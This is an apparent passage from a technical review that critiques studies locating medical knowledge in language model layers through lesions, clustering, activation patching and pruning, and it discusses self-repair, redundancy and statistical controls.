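Both Gemma models also show what the researchers call a collapse, in which the points on the UMAP plots bunch together at intermediate layers and spread out again by the final layers. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that these layers waste some of the model's capacity, but don't know whether the architecture, the training method or the training data causes the collapse. MedGemma's extra training neither caused the collapse nor removed it, so the cause is probably something the two models share.

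Information can survive the collapse. A linear formula could still predict age almost perfectly from Gemma's vectors at layer 34, about halfway up the stack. The vectors may look alike because a few enormous numbers, the massive activations discussed earlier, dominate them. Suppose one number is about 10,000 on every prompt, and the numbers that distinguish lupus from asthma differ by 5. A method that compares the directions of whole vectors would find the two prompts nearly identical, although later layers could still use the difference. A lesion that disturbs those enormous numbers could damage answers on every subject. The study doesn't test whether they link the collapse to the fragility of the Gemma models. Repeating the UMAP analysis without the few largest numbers in each vector would be an easy first check.

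More pairs of general and medical models would also help show whether medical training changes the effect of removing a layer. Marinescu and colleagues analysed six further medical models, including Meditron and OpenBioLLM, which derives from Llama 3, but the tables for these models contain no lesion scores either. Symptoms clustered about as well in these six (0.06 to 0.10, averaged over layers) as in Llama3.3-70B (0.08), so medical training again seems to have made little difference to clustering.

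### From four methods to a knowledge map

The knowledge map charts the layer ranges that the methods pick out for each concept. For lesions, saliency and patching, the researchers used the percentile rule described earlier, which marks about a quarter of the layers. For the UMAP analysis, they marked the layers where the score rose fastest. The second column below gives the ranges for Llama3.3-70B, and the last column gives the layer with the highest score in the researchers' tables. That score comes from prediction for age, patching for doses, and clustering for the other concepts.

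| Concept | Range on the map | Share of the 80 layers | Layer with the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0–5 | 8% | 3 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 45% | 63 |
| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 | 8% or 14% | 58 |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 39% | 75 (by mechanism), 78 (by specialty) |
| Doses | 0–40 | 51% | 79 |

From these ranges, Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. They suggest targeting the layers they identified when fine-tuning the model for medicine or making it unlearn a medical bias. For doses, that advice only narrows the search to about half the model. Together, the ranges for the five concepts cover layers 0–45 without a gap, so they give little support to the idea that the model stores each concept in specific layers.

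Several ranges also start at layer 0, where cornerstone layers tend to be. The early ranges for age, symptoms and diseases might therefore appear even if those layers had no special connection with medicine.

Another problem with combining the methods is that they test the same concept with different questions, and the table of prompts shows that this is not limited to age. Under "drugs", the lesion question is about side effects, while the saliency and patching prompts are about which drug treats a condition. When two methods give different results, the cause could be either the methods or the questions. Running all four methods on the same questions would remove this ambiguity.

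The printed template for one saliency prompt pairs pneumonia with headache as the main symptom, but a doctor would more likely name cough or fever. The researchers substituted other values into the template, so the pair may be only an illustration. If they did use it, the gradient measured which layers would make the model more likely to give a poor answer.

### An early rise and a late peak

For every concept except age, the highest score in the table falls outside the range on the map. For instance, Llama's symptom clusters score highest at layer 63, but the map's ranges for symptoms end at layer 40. Most of this gap could come from placing the UMAP ranges where the score rises fastest.

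In an invented example, the silhouette score rises from −0.10 at layer 0 to 0.10 at layer 10, and then to 0.19 at layer 63. It rises by 0.02 per layer up to layer 10 and by less than 0.002 per layer afterwards. The fastest-rise rule would mark layers 0–10, while a rule based on the highest score would mark the region around layer 63.

Both rules are defensible because they test different things. The highest score shows where the groups are easiest to tell apart. The fastest rise shows where the model adds most of the information that separates them, which is closer to what people usually mean by storage. But the fastest rise also favours early layers for a reason unrelated to medicine. The vector at the full stop of "A patient has headache." starts out the same for every symptom, because it represents only a full stop. The first layers must bring in the name of the symptom, so the score is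 likely to jump there. Sentences such as "A man plays tennis", grouped by type of sport, would probably produce the same early jump. Running the analysis on them would show how much of the early rise is common to all subjects.

The clusters are weak. Llama's best scores are 0.19 for symptoms and 0.16 for diseases, so the groups overlap heavily even at the best layer. The researchers also report that Llama groups drugs better by medical specialty (0.19 ± 0.13 at best) than by mechanism of action (0.07 ± 0.08). These plus-or-minus values are large relative to the scores, and in GPT-OSS-120B both groupings reach 0.07. The difference therefore looks like a tendency of Llama rather than a general rule about how language models organise drugs.

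Marinescu and colleagues report that the models often encode age in a non-linear way, sometimes with a break, such as one around age 18 in Llama. They suggest that the model may treat young people as a separate group and might be biased towards them in other ways. Yet a linear formula predicted age from Llama's vectors with an average R² of 0.98 across all layers, where 1 is perfect. The two findings are compatible. If one number in the vector equals the age and another equals its square, the points form a curve, but a linear formula that uses only the first number still recovers the age exactly. UMAP can also split a continuous line, so a gap on a UMAP plot is weaker evidence of a break than a gap in the original vectors would be.

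The researchers also wrote nine sentences for each of several diseases, running from good health to death, and found that the stages form something like a circle at certain layers. In an orderly sequence, the second stage would be closest to the first, and the eighth would be closest to the last. At Llama's final layer, on average, the stage closest to good health was number 7.5 and the stage closest to death was number 4.5. Each stage had only one sentence per disease, so the circle may partly reflect wording. For example, "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" differs from a sentence about intubation in length and vocabulary as well as severity. Testing several paraphrases of each stage would show whether the circle still appears when the wording changes.

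### The later pattern in Qwen and GPT-OSS

In Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of the analyses point to the second half of the layers, rather than the first half as in Llama. If the difference is real, a rule such as "medical facts sit in the first half" can't hold for all models, and anyone who wants to edit a model would have to map that model first.

However, the clustering scores show little sign of an opposite pattern. The table gives the position of the highest-scoring layer in the stack, from 0% for the first layer to 100% for the last.

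| Concept | Llama3.3-70B | Qwen-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Diseases | 73% | 95% | 91% |
| Drugs by mechanism | 95% | 98% | 86% |
| Drugs by specialty | 99% | 92% | 94% |

By this measure, all three models separate medical groups best near their final layers, with Llama only slightly earlier for symptoms and diseases. The contrast on the maps must therefore come from where the scores rise fastest, from the other three methods, or from both. Hinostroza and colleagues found that a measure based on activations can poorly predict the damage from removing a layer, so the lesion results may still differ between models even though clustering peaks late in all three. Without published lesion scores for each concept, readers can't easily tell how much of the contrast between Llama and the other two models is supported by the lesions.

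### Patching scores that are too large

The evidence for doses has a problem of its own. Researchers usually scale the effect of a patch so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully restores the answer to the clean prompt:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Here the clean prompt mentions 5 mg of amlodipine, the corrupted one mentions 100 mg, and LD is the logit of "stable" minus the logit of "dead". Most values should lie between 0 and 1, but the average is 2.20 over Llama's layers and 5.16 over Qwen's, with a standard deviation of 7.84 for Qwen. Among the six additional medical models, the averages range from −3.43 for PMC LLaMA 13B to 12.06 for Clinical Camel 70B.

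Values like these can arise when the logit difference (LD) is nearly the same for both doses. Suppose LD is 1.0 for 5 mg and 0.9 for 100 mg. If a patch raises the 100 mg value to 1.3, LD changes by only 0.4, but the effect is (1.3 − 0.9) / (1.0 − 0.9) = 4 because the denominator is so small. Amlodipine may be prone to this problem. A dose of 100 mg is dangerous, at ten times the usual daily maximum, but patients can survive it with treatment, so a medically accurate model need not score "dead" much higher than the alternative.

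If the whole residual stream after the last layer is replaced with the one from the clean run, the model must give exactly the clean answer, and the effect must be 1. The reported value for Llama at that layer is 2.64, so either the patch replaced only part of the stream or the researchers scaled the effect in another way. In either case, a score above 1 is not evidence that a layer holds especially much knowledge about doses. The result would be much easier to interpret if the researchers left out prompt pairs that the model hardly distinguishes and reported the raw change in LD.

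### How often methods agree by chance

Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because even human experts don't understand a model's internal representations well enough to mark the correct layers. They argue that a result on which several of their four methods agree deserves much more confidence than a result from one, because the methods rest on entirely different assumptions.

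This is a good argument in principle, and its strength depends on how often the methods would agree by accident. Suppose three methods each mark a random quarter of the layers. The chance that at least two of them mark a given layer is

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 = 16%

In an 80-layer model, the methods would appear to agree on 12 or 13 layers by chance alone. With four methods, the chance of such agreement at any given layer rises to 26%, or about 21 layers in total.

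Smoothing makes accidental agreement look more convincing because it groups the marked layers into runs. In the extreme case, each method marks a single band of 20 neighbouring layers at a random position among the 80. Two such bands share at least one layer 54% of the time, and with three methods, at least two of the bands overlap 95% of the time. A region where two of the three methods agree is therefore useful evidence only if the overlap is larger than chance would produce.

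To estimate how much the methods would overlap by chance, a researcher can shift each method's marks by a random number of layers, wrapping any that pass the last layer around to the beginning. This keeps runs of adjacent marked layers intact but breaks any connection between the methods. Repeating it a thousand times gives a distribution of chance overlaps to compare with the observed overlap.

The evidence is even weaker when methods agree only on which half of the model is involved. For doses, Marinescu and colleagues note that saliency and patching identify different layers but both point to the first half, and they treat this as support for a broader conclusion. Two methods that each picked a half at random would agree half the time. With three methods, at least two would always agree, because there are only two halves.

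The methods can also agree for reasons other than chance or medicine. For example, lesions and saliency may both mark layer 0 because every answer depends on it. Mapping geography questions with the same methods and rules would reveal such layers. The researchers released their code, which makes this comparison easier to run.

A researcher could also create some of the missing ground truth by inventing a disease, writing a few hundred sentences about its symptoms and treatment, and training the model on them while allowing only layers 30–33 to change. Whatever the model learned about the disease would then depend on changes in those four layers. If lesions, saliency and patching all marked layers 30–33 for questions about the invented disease, and marked the newly trained layers when the researcher repeated the training in a different part of the model, the maps of real diseases would deserve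 more trust. If the methods marked layers 0–5 no matter which layers the researcher trained, the early ranges on Llama's map would probably be a product of the methods.

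## Why a small drop does not show that a layer is empty

Suppose a model still names metformin as the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes after a researcher removes layer 20. The layer may have contributed nothing to the answer, or it may have contributed a lot. In the second case, another layer may supply the same information (redundancy), or later layers may change their output in a way that offsets the loss (self-repair). Any of these could produce a flat lesion curve, so the robustness of Llama3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B is weak evidence of which layers hold medical knowledge.

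The invented example in the table shows that accuracy alone can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair. Each number is how much one part of the model adds to metformin's margin over the highest-scoring wrong drug. The model answers correctly if that margin is above zero.

| Case | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Everything else | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy, intact model | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
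| Redundancy, layer 20 removed | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Self-repair, intact model | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Self-repair, layer 20 removed | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The answer is right in every row. Under both redundancy and self-repair, removing only layer 24 also leaves it right, with a margin of 2, while removing layers 20 and 24 makes it wrong, with a margin of −1. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can remove layer 20 while holding layer 24's output at its value from the intact run. The margin is still 2 under redundancy but falls to −1 under self-repair, because layer 24's output can no longer change to make up for the loss.

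### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer's attention and MLP in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the part itself adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held constant.
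- The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the part's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers react.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of a lesion was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since a lesion also deprives later layers of input they might use. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

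To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each lesion. In one example, they replaced the attention output of layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then added much more to the right answer's score than it had in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs, which often lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the lesion.

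In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation by later layers was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the attention output explained 92% of the variation in its size. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs lowering the score less, and very little came from other attention layers taking over.

Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because their output affects the model's answer mainly through later layers. A small direct effect is therefore no better evidence that a layer is empty than a small total effect is.

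The model developed backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails. Their 70% figure may not apply to a medical layer lesion, because they replaced only attention or only an MLP, and only at the last token. An identity lesion at every token leaves later layers with less information to use.

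### Self-repair without a second copy

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

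Some of this repair comes from rescaling and needs no response from any other head or MLP. Before a model converts its final vector into scores, it rescales the vector to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. The rescaling multiplies the scores of right and wrong drugs by the same factor, so it can hide damage to a logit difference but cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one.

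Whole layers also respond to each other in the intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. The researchers added α times the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input, with α between −1 and 1, and the cancellation changed roughly in proportion to α. Setting α to −1 removes the previous layer's contribution, which for the next layer amounts to an identity lesion. The next layer then added something in the direction of the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers.

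A later layer can reduce a lesion's effect in this way even if it holds no information about diabetes. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces part of the cancellation to a general damping, in which a layer's MLP shrinks the incoming vector in every direction. If later damping normally removes 30% of a contribution of 10, losing that contribution changes the final vector by only 7. The direct effect of 10 then exceeds the total effect of 7, although no other layer has replaced the lost contribution.

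### Backup or reduced opposition

Researchers disagree about whether self-repair involves real backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a well-studied case in GPT-2 small that uses the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Li and Janson. Three attention heads play a large part in producing the right name. Removing all three lowered the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier work did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

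Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a lesion recruits nothing new. They asked four models of 7–9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set the strength λ of these neurons' signal to 1 (as in the intact model), 0 (no information about the verdict), −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict) and values in between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units, such as neurons, contributed to the verdict. Their model of this contribution is

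E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered signal. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 units changed roughly in a straight line. In 52 of them γ was negative, so they opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. The evidence is limited to one kind of question, and the researchers had picked the units because their weights linked them to words for truth or falsity. But the same pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small, which makes it harder to read the heads' response there simply as backups switching on.

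Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and measured how much different changes contributed to repair on sentences of the same kind. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32, the net change in all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and rescaling contributed the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 could include both real backups and further reductions in opposition, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

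For medical knowledge, the difference between a backup and reduced opposition matters because only a backup suggests that the model can get the fact from somewhere else. Suppose layer 20 adds 4 to the metformin margin, layer 24 subtracts 2 and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3. Without layer 20, layer 24 has nothing to oppose and adds 0, so the margin is 1 whether layer 20 is removed alone or with layer 24. In the earlier table's backup example, removing both layers made the answer wrong. A joint lesion can therefore distinguish the two cases, even though both look like self-repair after a single lesion.

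Self-repair also seems to depend on model size. Gupta and colleagues studied Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order, and removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the margin. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, mostly through reduced suppression. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12.

If this holds for medical facts, self-repair is unlikely to be the main reason that very large models tolerate losing a layer. Redundancy, or each layer's small contribution in a deep model, would be more likely. But McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration on factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the task and the type of lesion may matter as much as size.

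### Removing up to half of the layers

If single lesions can miss what a layer holds, removing many layers is an obvious next step. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, did this with seven models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose which n neighbouring layers to remove, they compared the last token's vector x(l), as it enters layer l, with the vector x(l+n) that enters n layers later:

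d = (1/π) arccos[x(l) · x(l+n) / (|x(l)| |x(l+n)|)]

They removed the block with the smallest average d, the one that turned the vector least. This was usually a block of deeper layers that did not include the last one. They then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary web text.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed near its original level until a large share of the layers were removed, then fell sharply to the level of guessing. The fall came after removal of about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

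Healing raised MMLU accuracy only modestly but restored the prediction of ordinary text to near its original level. Healing mattered much more when the researchers removed the deepest layers, except the last, without comparing vectors. Accuracy then fell quickly without healing, but with healing it nearly matched that of the method that compared vectors. Gromov and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model new facts. This is plausible, since the fine-tuning was short and used general text.

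Like Song and colleagues, they link knowledge mainly to shallow layers and reasoning to deeper ones. As evidence, they report that scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as they removed any layers. But MMLU accuracy after removing the deeper layers shows only that the model could answer those questions without them. The deeper layers could still hold copies of facts that the shallow layers supply.

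Some deeper layers may really contribute little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on one another, although nearly all layers seem to matter for predicting the current token. Its comparison of models of different depths suggests that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5 models of several sizes underuse their depth in a similar way. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises one proposed cause, which is that the variance of the residual stream grows with depth in the usual transformer design, so deep layers come close to passing their input through unchanged.

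### Pruned models on medical tests

In an early medical example of pruning, *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021) removed the top layers of PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, and fine-tuned the rest for each task. Without its top half, the model was about as good as the full model at tasks such as finding disease names in text. However, its scores fell by up to 3–4 points on identifying relations between terms and by up to 6–13 points on answering questions. A researcher who tested only name-finding would have concluded that the top half was dispensable.

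Recent pruning results on medical exams are weak evidence about where a model stores knowledge, although the scores look better. *GradPruner* (2026) reports that a pruned Llama 3 model scored 0.637 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, compared with 0.633 for the full model. On PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, it scored 0.594–0.597 compared with 0.607. However, *GradPruner* used 40,000 MedMCQA questions for fine-tuning, which could have taught the pruned model facts it had lost. The method also merges some layers instead of just discarding them, and without merging, the MedMCQA score was about 0.60.

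*Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation* (2025) has the same limitation, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical data after pruning neurons. Performance stayed fairly stable up to about 50% pruning for Gemma 7B and 67% for Llama 3 8B. A better test of whether the original model needed the removed neurons for its medical knowledge would be to fine-tune on text with no medical content and also report the scores from before fine-tuning.

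Stable accuracy can also hide a change in how the model reaches its answers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed up to 12 attention layers from Llama-2 and measured how well explanations of its answers reflected what the model relied on. These measures rose and fell as more layers were removed, and did not always follow the loss of accuracy.

### Sharing credit between two layers

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on a set of drug questions, after correction for guessing. In one version of the model, either layer A or layer B alone is enough to keep the score at 0.6. In another version, the model needs both layers to reach that score.

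| Layers left in place | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If either layer A or layer B is enough on its own, removing just one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.6. A single-layer lesion curve would therefore show no drop at either layer, even though together they account for the whole score.

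The Shapley value, the average contribution that Zhang and colleagues used to rank layers, avoids this mistake. For layer i in a model with L layers, it is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of layers that exclude i, |S| is the number of layers in S, and v(S) is the score when only the layers in S are in place. For layer A, the sets are the empty set and B alone, each with a weight of ½:

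φ(A) = ½(0.6 − 0) + ½(0.6 − 0.6) = 0.3

Layer B also gets 0.3, so the two values add up to the full 0.6.

But both layers also get 0.3 if the model needs both, since ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.6 − 0) = 0.3. The Shapley value shows that the layers matter without showing whether they duplicate each other or work together. The interaction between them does show this:

interaction(A, B) = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

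Suppose lesioning two layers together causes a drop of 0.6. If either layer is enough, lesioning only one causes no drop, so the joint drop minus the two single drops is 0.6 − 0 − 0 = 0.6. If the model needs both layers, lesioning either one causes the full drop, and the result is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6.

Negative interactions occur in real models. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat (a unit of information) per token. Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For four sets of three neighbouring layers, the joint increase was 15–33% of the sum of the separate increases. For four sets of layers spaced four apart, it was 96–103%, so those layers acted almost independently.

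Exact Shapley values for 80 layers would require testing 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. A researcher can estimate them by removing the layers one at a time in a random order, crediting each layer with the drop caused by its removal, and averaging over many orders. If either A or B is enough, the one removed first gets 0 and the other gets 0.6. The credit for A or B therefore has a standard deviation of 0.3 between orders, and averaging over 1,000 orders gives a standard error of about 0.01. Each order involves 79 partly lesioned models, so 1,000 orders with 200 questions take about 15.8 million answers, compared with 16,000 for an ordinary single-layer curve.

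Much of that effort would be spent testing models that no longer work. Once a cornerstone layer is removed, removing any other layer has almost no further effect on performance, and a given cornerstone layer is removed before the layer of interest in half of all orders. It is more practical to keep the cornerstone layers in place and calculate exact values for a shortlist of ten layers, which requires testing 1,024 combinations.

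### Searching for a backup

A researcher who suspects that layer 20 has a backup can remove layer 20 and then lesion each remaining layer, one at a time. Removing a backup layer does much more damage when layer 20 is missing than when it is present. In an 80-layer model, this search takes 79 further lesions, compared with 3,160 for testing every pair.

Gong and colleagues used this approach on attention heads in GPT-2 small. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. They also proved that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in such measurements, so a more sensitive single-layer test would not always tell them apart.

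When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. This control matters because a model that has already lost one layer may simply be more fragile. A medical study could add lesions of the same size with random content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used this control in an image model and found that compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

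If layer 20 and two other layers can each supply the answer, removing layer 20 and one of the others still causes no drop in performance. The researcher would see a drop only after removing all three. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) extends the idea of an interaction to larger sets of layers by isolating the part of a computation that no smaller set explains.

### A neuron-ablation study on medical exams

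In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied whether telling a model to answer as a medical student, a resident or a surgeon changes how it reasons. They removed parts of several layers at once and tested the ablated models on medical questions. They used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the title refers to medical LLMs.

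For each role, they compared the model's internal vectors with and without the role prompt and picked the four layers that changed most. In those layers, they zeroed the 5% of neurons that changed most. In their formula, these "neurons" are entries in a layer's hidden state. If that is the full residual stream, the lesion also erases what earlier layers had written to those entries, so the damage can't be attributed to the selected layers alone.

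In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, fell by 0.051 for the resident prompt, 0.060 for the student prompt and 0.046 for a prompt describing a doctor in China. Lesioning neurons picked for one role did about as much damage under another. The researchers conclude that the roles share the same reasoning pathway. The similar drops give this some support, but a non-significant difference between roles doesn't prove that the roles are the same.

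Liang and colleagues also varied the size of the lesion. They report these figures as drops in accuracy. MMLU-Med is a set of medical and biological questions from MMLU.

| Layers | Neurons zeroed per layer | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3% | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.624 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.460 | 0.502 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.493 | 0.543 | 0.704 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.427 | 0.489 | 0.599 |
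| 6 | 5% | 0.436 | 0.493 | 0.626 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.731 |
| 8 | 3% | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.703 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.528 | 0.563 | 0.744 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.547 | 0.574 | 0.757 |

The paper describes this as a clear dose-response relationship, in which stronger lesions consistently do more damage. The drop does grow in every case as the share of neurons lesioned rises from 3% to 5% to 10%, but it does not always grow with the number of layers. At 3% and 5%, going from four layers to six makes the drop smaller on all three exams. These decreases are small enough to be due to chance, but they contradict the claim of a consistent increase.

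A bigger problem is that the figures are hard to interpret as drops. With four layers and 5% of neurons lesioned, the table gives 0.460 for MedQA, about nine times the drops reported for the 32-billion-parameter model with the same settings. The table doesn't name its model, so a smaller, more fragile model might explain some of the gap. But a drop of 0.757 on MMLU-Med would leave even a perfect model with an accuracy of 0.243, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The lesioned model would have to be failing to give usable answers. If the figures are instead the accuracies that remained, stronger lesions mostly improved the model, which is also implausible. Until the researchers clarify what the table measures, it is not good evidence about how medical knowledge declines with damage.

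As a control, Liang and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. They show the results only in a chart and do not give the numbers or test the difference. They also did not include non-medical questions, so even a clear gap between the selected and random neurons would show only that neurons sensitive to role prompts matter for answering exam questions, not that they hold medical facts.

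### Results that would favour distributed storage

Redundancy and distributed storage can both explain why removing one layer lowers performance only slightly while removing several together lowers it a lot. Removing random sets of layers can help tell the two apart. The table gives the expected results for one fact in an idealised 80-layer model, where "strength" is the margin by which the right answer outscores the others.

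| How the model stores the fact | One layer removed | Eight random layers removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one layer | All strength lost for one layer, none for the other 79 | All strength lost in 10% of draws, none in the rest |
| In two layers that can each supply it | None lost | All strength lost in 0.9% of draws, none in the rest |
| In equal shares across all layers | About 1% lost for every layer | 10% lost in every draw |

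Averaged over many draws, the loss is 10% whether a fact is stored in one layer or in equal shares across the layers. The average loss also grows at the same steady rate in both cases as the researcher removes more layers, so a gradual decline in average performance is not enough to show that storage is distributed. The researcher also needs to measure how much the loss varies between sets of the same size. If removing any set of eight layers does similar damage to the same fact, that favours distributed storage.

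Removing random sets of layers is a poor way to find redundancy, because eight randomly chosen layers rarely include both members of a redundant pair. It is much more efficient to remove a suspected layer first and then search for its backup.

In a real model, removing eight layers will also cause general damage, so the researcher should keep the cornerstone layers in place and subtract the drop on control questions from the drop on medical questions. If the model fails most of the control questions, the sets of removed layers are too large to show anything about medicine.

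The drop in performance also needs a continuous measure, such as the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose this difference starts at 5 and removing each layer reduces it by 1.1. The model still answers correctly after four removals and fails after the fifth, although every layer contributed equally. A sudden collapse in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the last layer removed held the knowledge.

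## Checking a location by patching, probing and editing

A lesion tests only whether the model needs a layer, so testing other senses of "stored" requires other methods. Activation patching tests whether a layer's activations account for the difference between two answers. A probe tests whether those activations contain a piece of information, and editing tests whether changing the layer's weights changes the answer.

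### How patching works

Patching uses two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different right answers. For example, one asks for the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes (metformin) and the other for the first-line drug for hypothyroidism (levothyroxine). The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the diabetes question, called the clean prompt, and save its activations.
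2. Run it on the hypothyroidism question, called the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards metformin.

The usual score is the normalised effect from the earlier discussion of drug doses, which is the change in LD that the patch causes divided by the gap in LD between the clean and corrupted prompts. Here LD is the logit of metformin minus the logit of levothyroxine. Suppose layers 20 and 24 each add 3 to LD on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, while the rest of the model adds −1 on both, so LD is 5 on the clean prompt and −7 on the corrupted one. Copying in the clean contribution of layer 20 raises LD from −7 to −1, so the effect is (−1 + 7) / (5 + 7) = 0.5.

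Layer 24 also gets 0.5. As in the earlier example of redundancy, removing either layer alone would leave the answer correct. Patching can therefore detect information that redundancy hides from a lesion study. With an effect of 0.5, however, the model still answers incorrectly, because an LD of −1 favours levothyroxine.

What a patch tests also depends on what the researcher copies. Copying a layer's contribution tests what that layer adds, while copying the whole residual stream at a token tests everything that has reached that token so far, including the word itself.

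Suppose the two prompts differ in a single token in the middle of the question. Copying the residual stream at that token before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the effect is exactly 1, regardless of any medical knowledge stored in the model. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token to choose the next word, so copying the stream at the earlier token has no effect. The curve for the differing token must therefore start at 1 and end at 0, and the curve for the final token must do the reverse. A high effect in the first few layers is not evidence of stored knowledge. The depth at which one curve falls and the other rises shows roughly where the model moves information from the differing token to the final one.

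### Drug groups

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) patched two 32-layer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B. Each question gave two compounds and asked which one belonged to a given drug group. In one pair of prompts, the compounds were ergotamine and araldite. Changing the group from "vasoconstrictor agents", which narrow blood vessels, to "bronchoconstrictor agents", which narrow the airways, changed the correct answer from ergotamine to araldite. Llama answered 90% of the questions correctly and OpenBioLLM 92%.

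Copying the residual stream at the tokens of the group name in the first ten layers shifted the model's answer. Tokens in the middle of the name had the largest effects, whereas earlier research on general facts had found the largest effects at the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues speculate that models may use different circuits to form drug groups than to handle other facts.

The wording of the prompts suggests a simpler explanation. Both group names in the example end in "agents", so the two prompts start with the same vector at that word. Copying this vector from one prompt to the other has no effect until attention has added information from the earlier words in the name, which differ. Repeating the analysis on pairs of names with different last tokens would show whether the middle tokens still have the largest effects.

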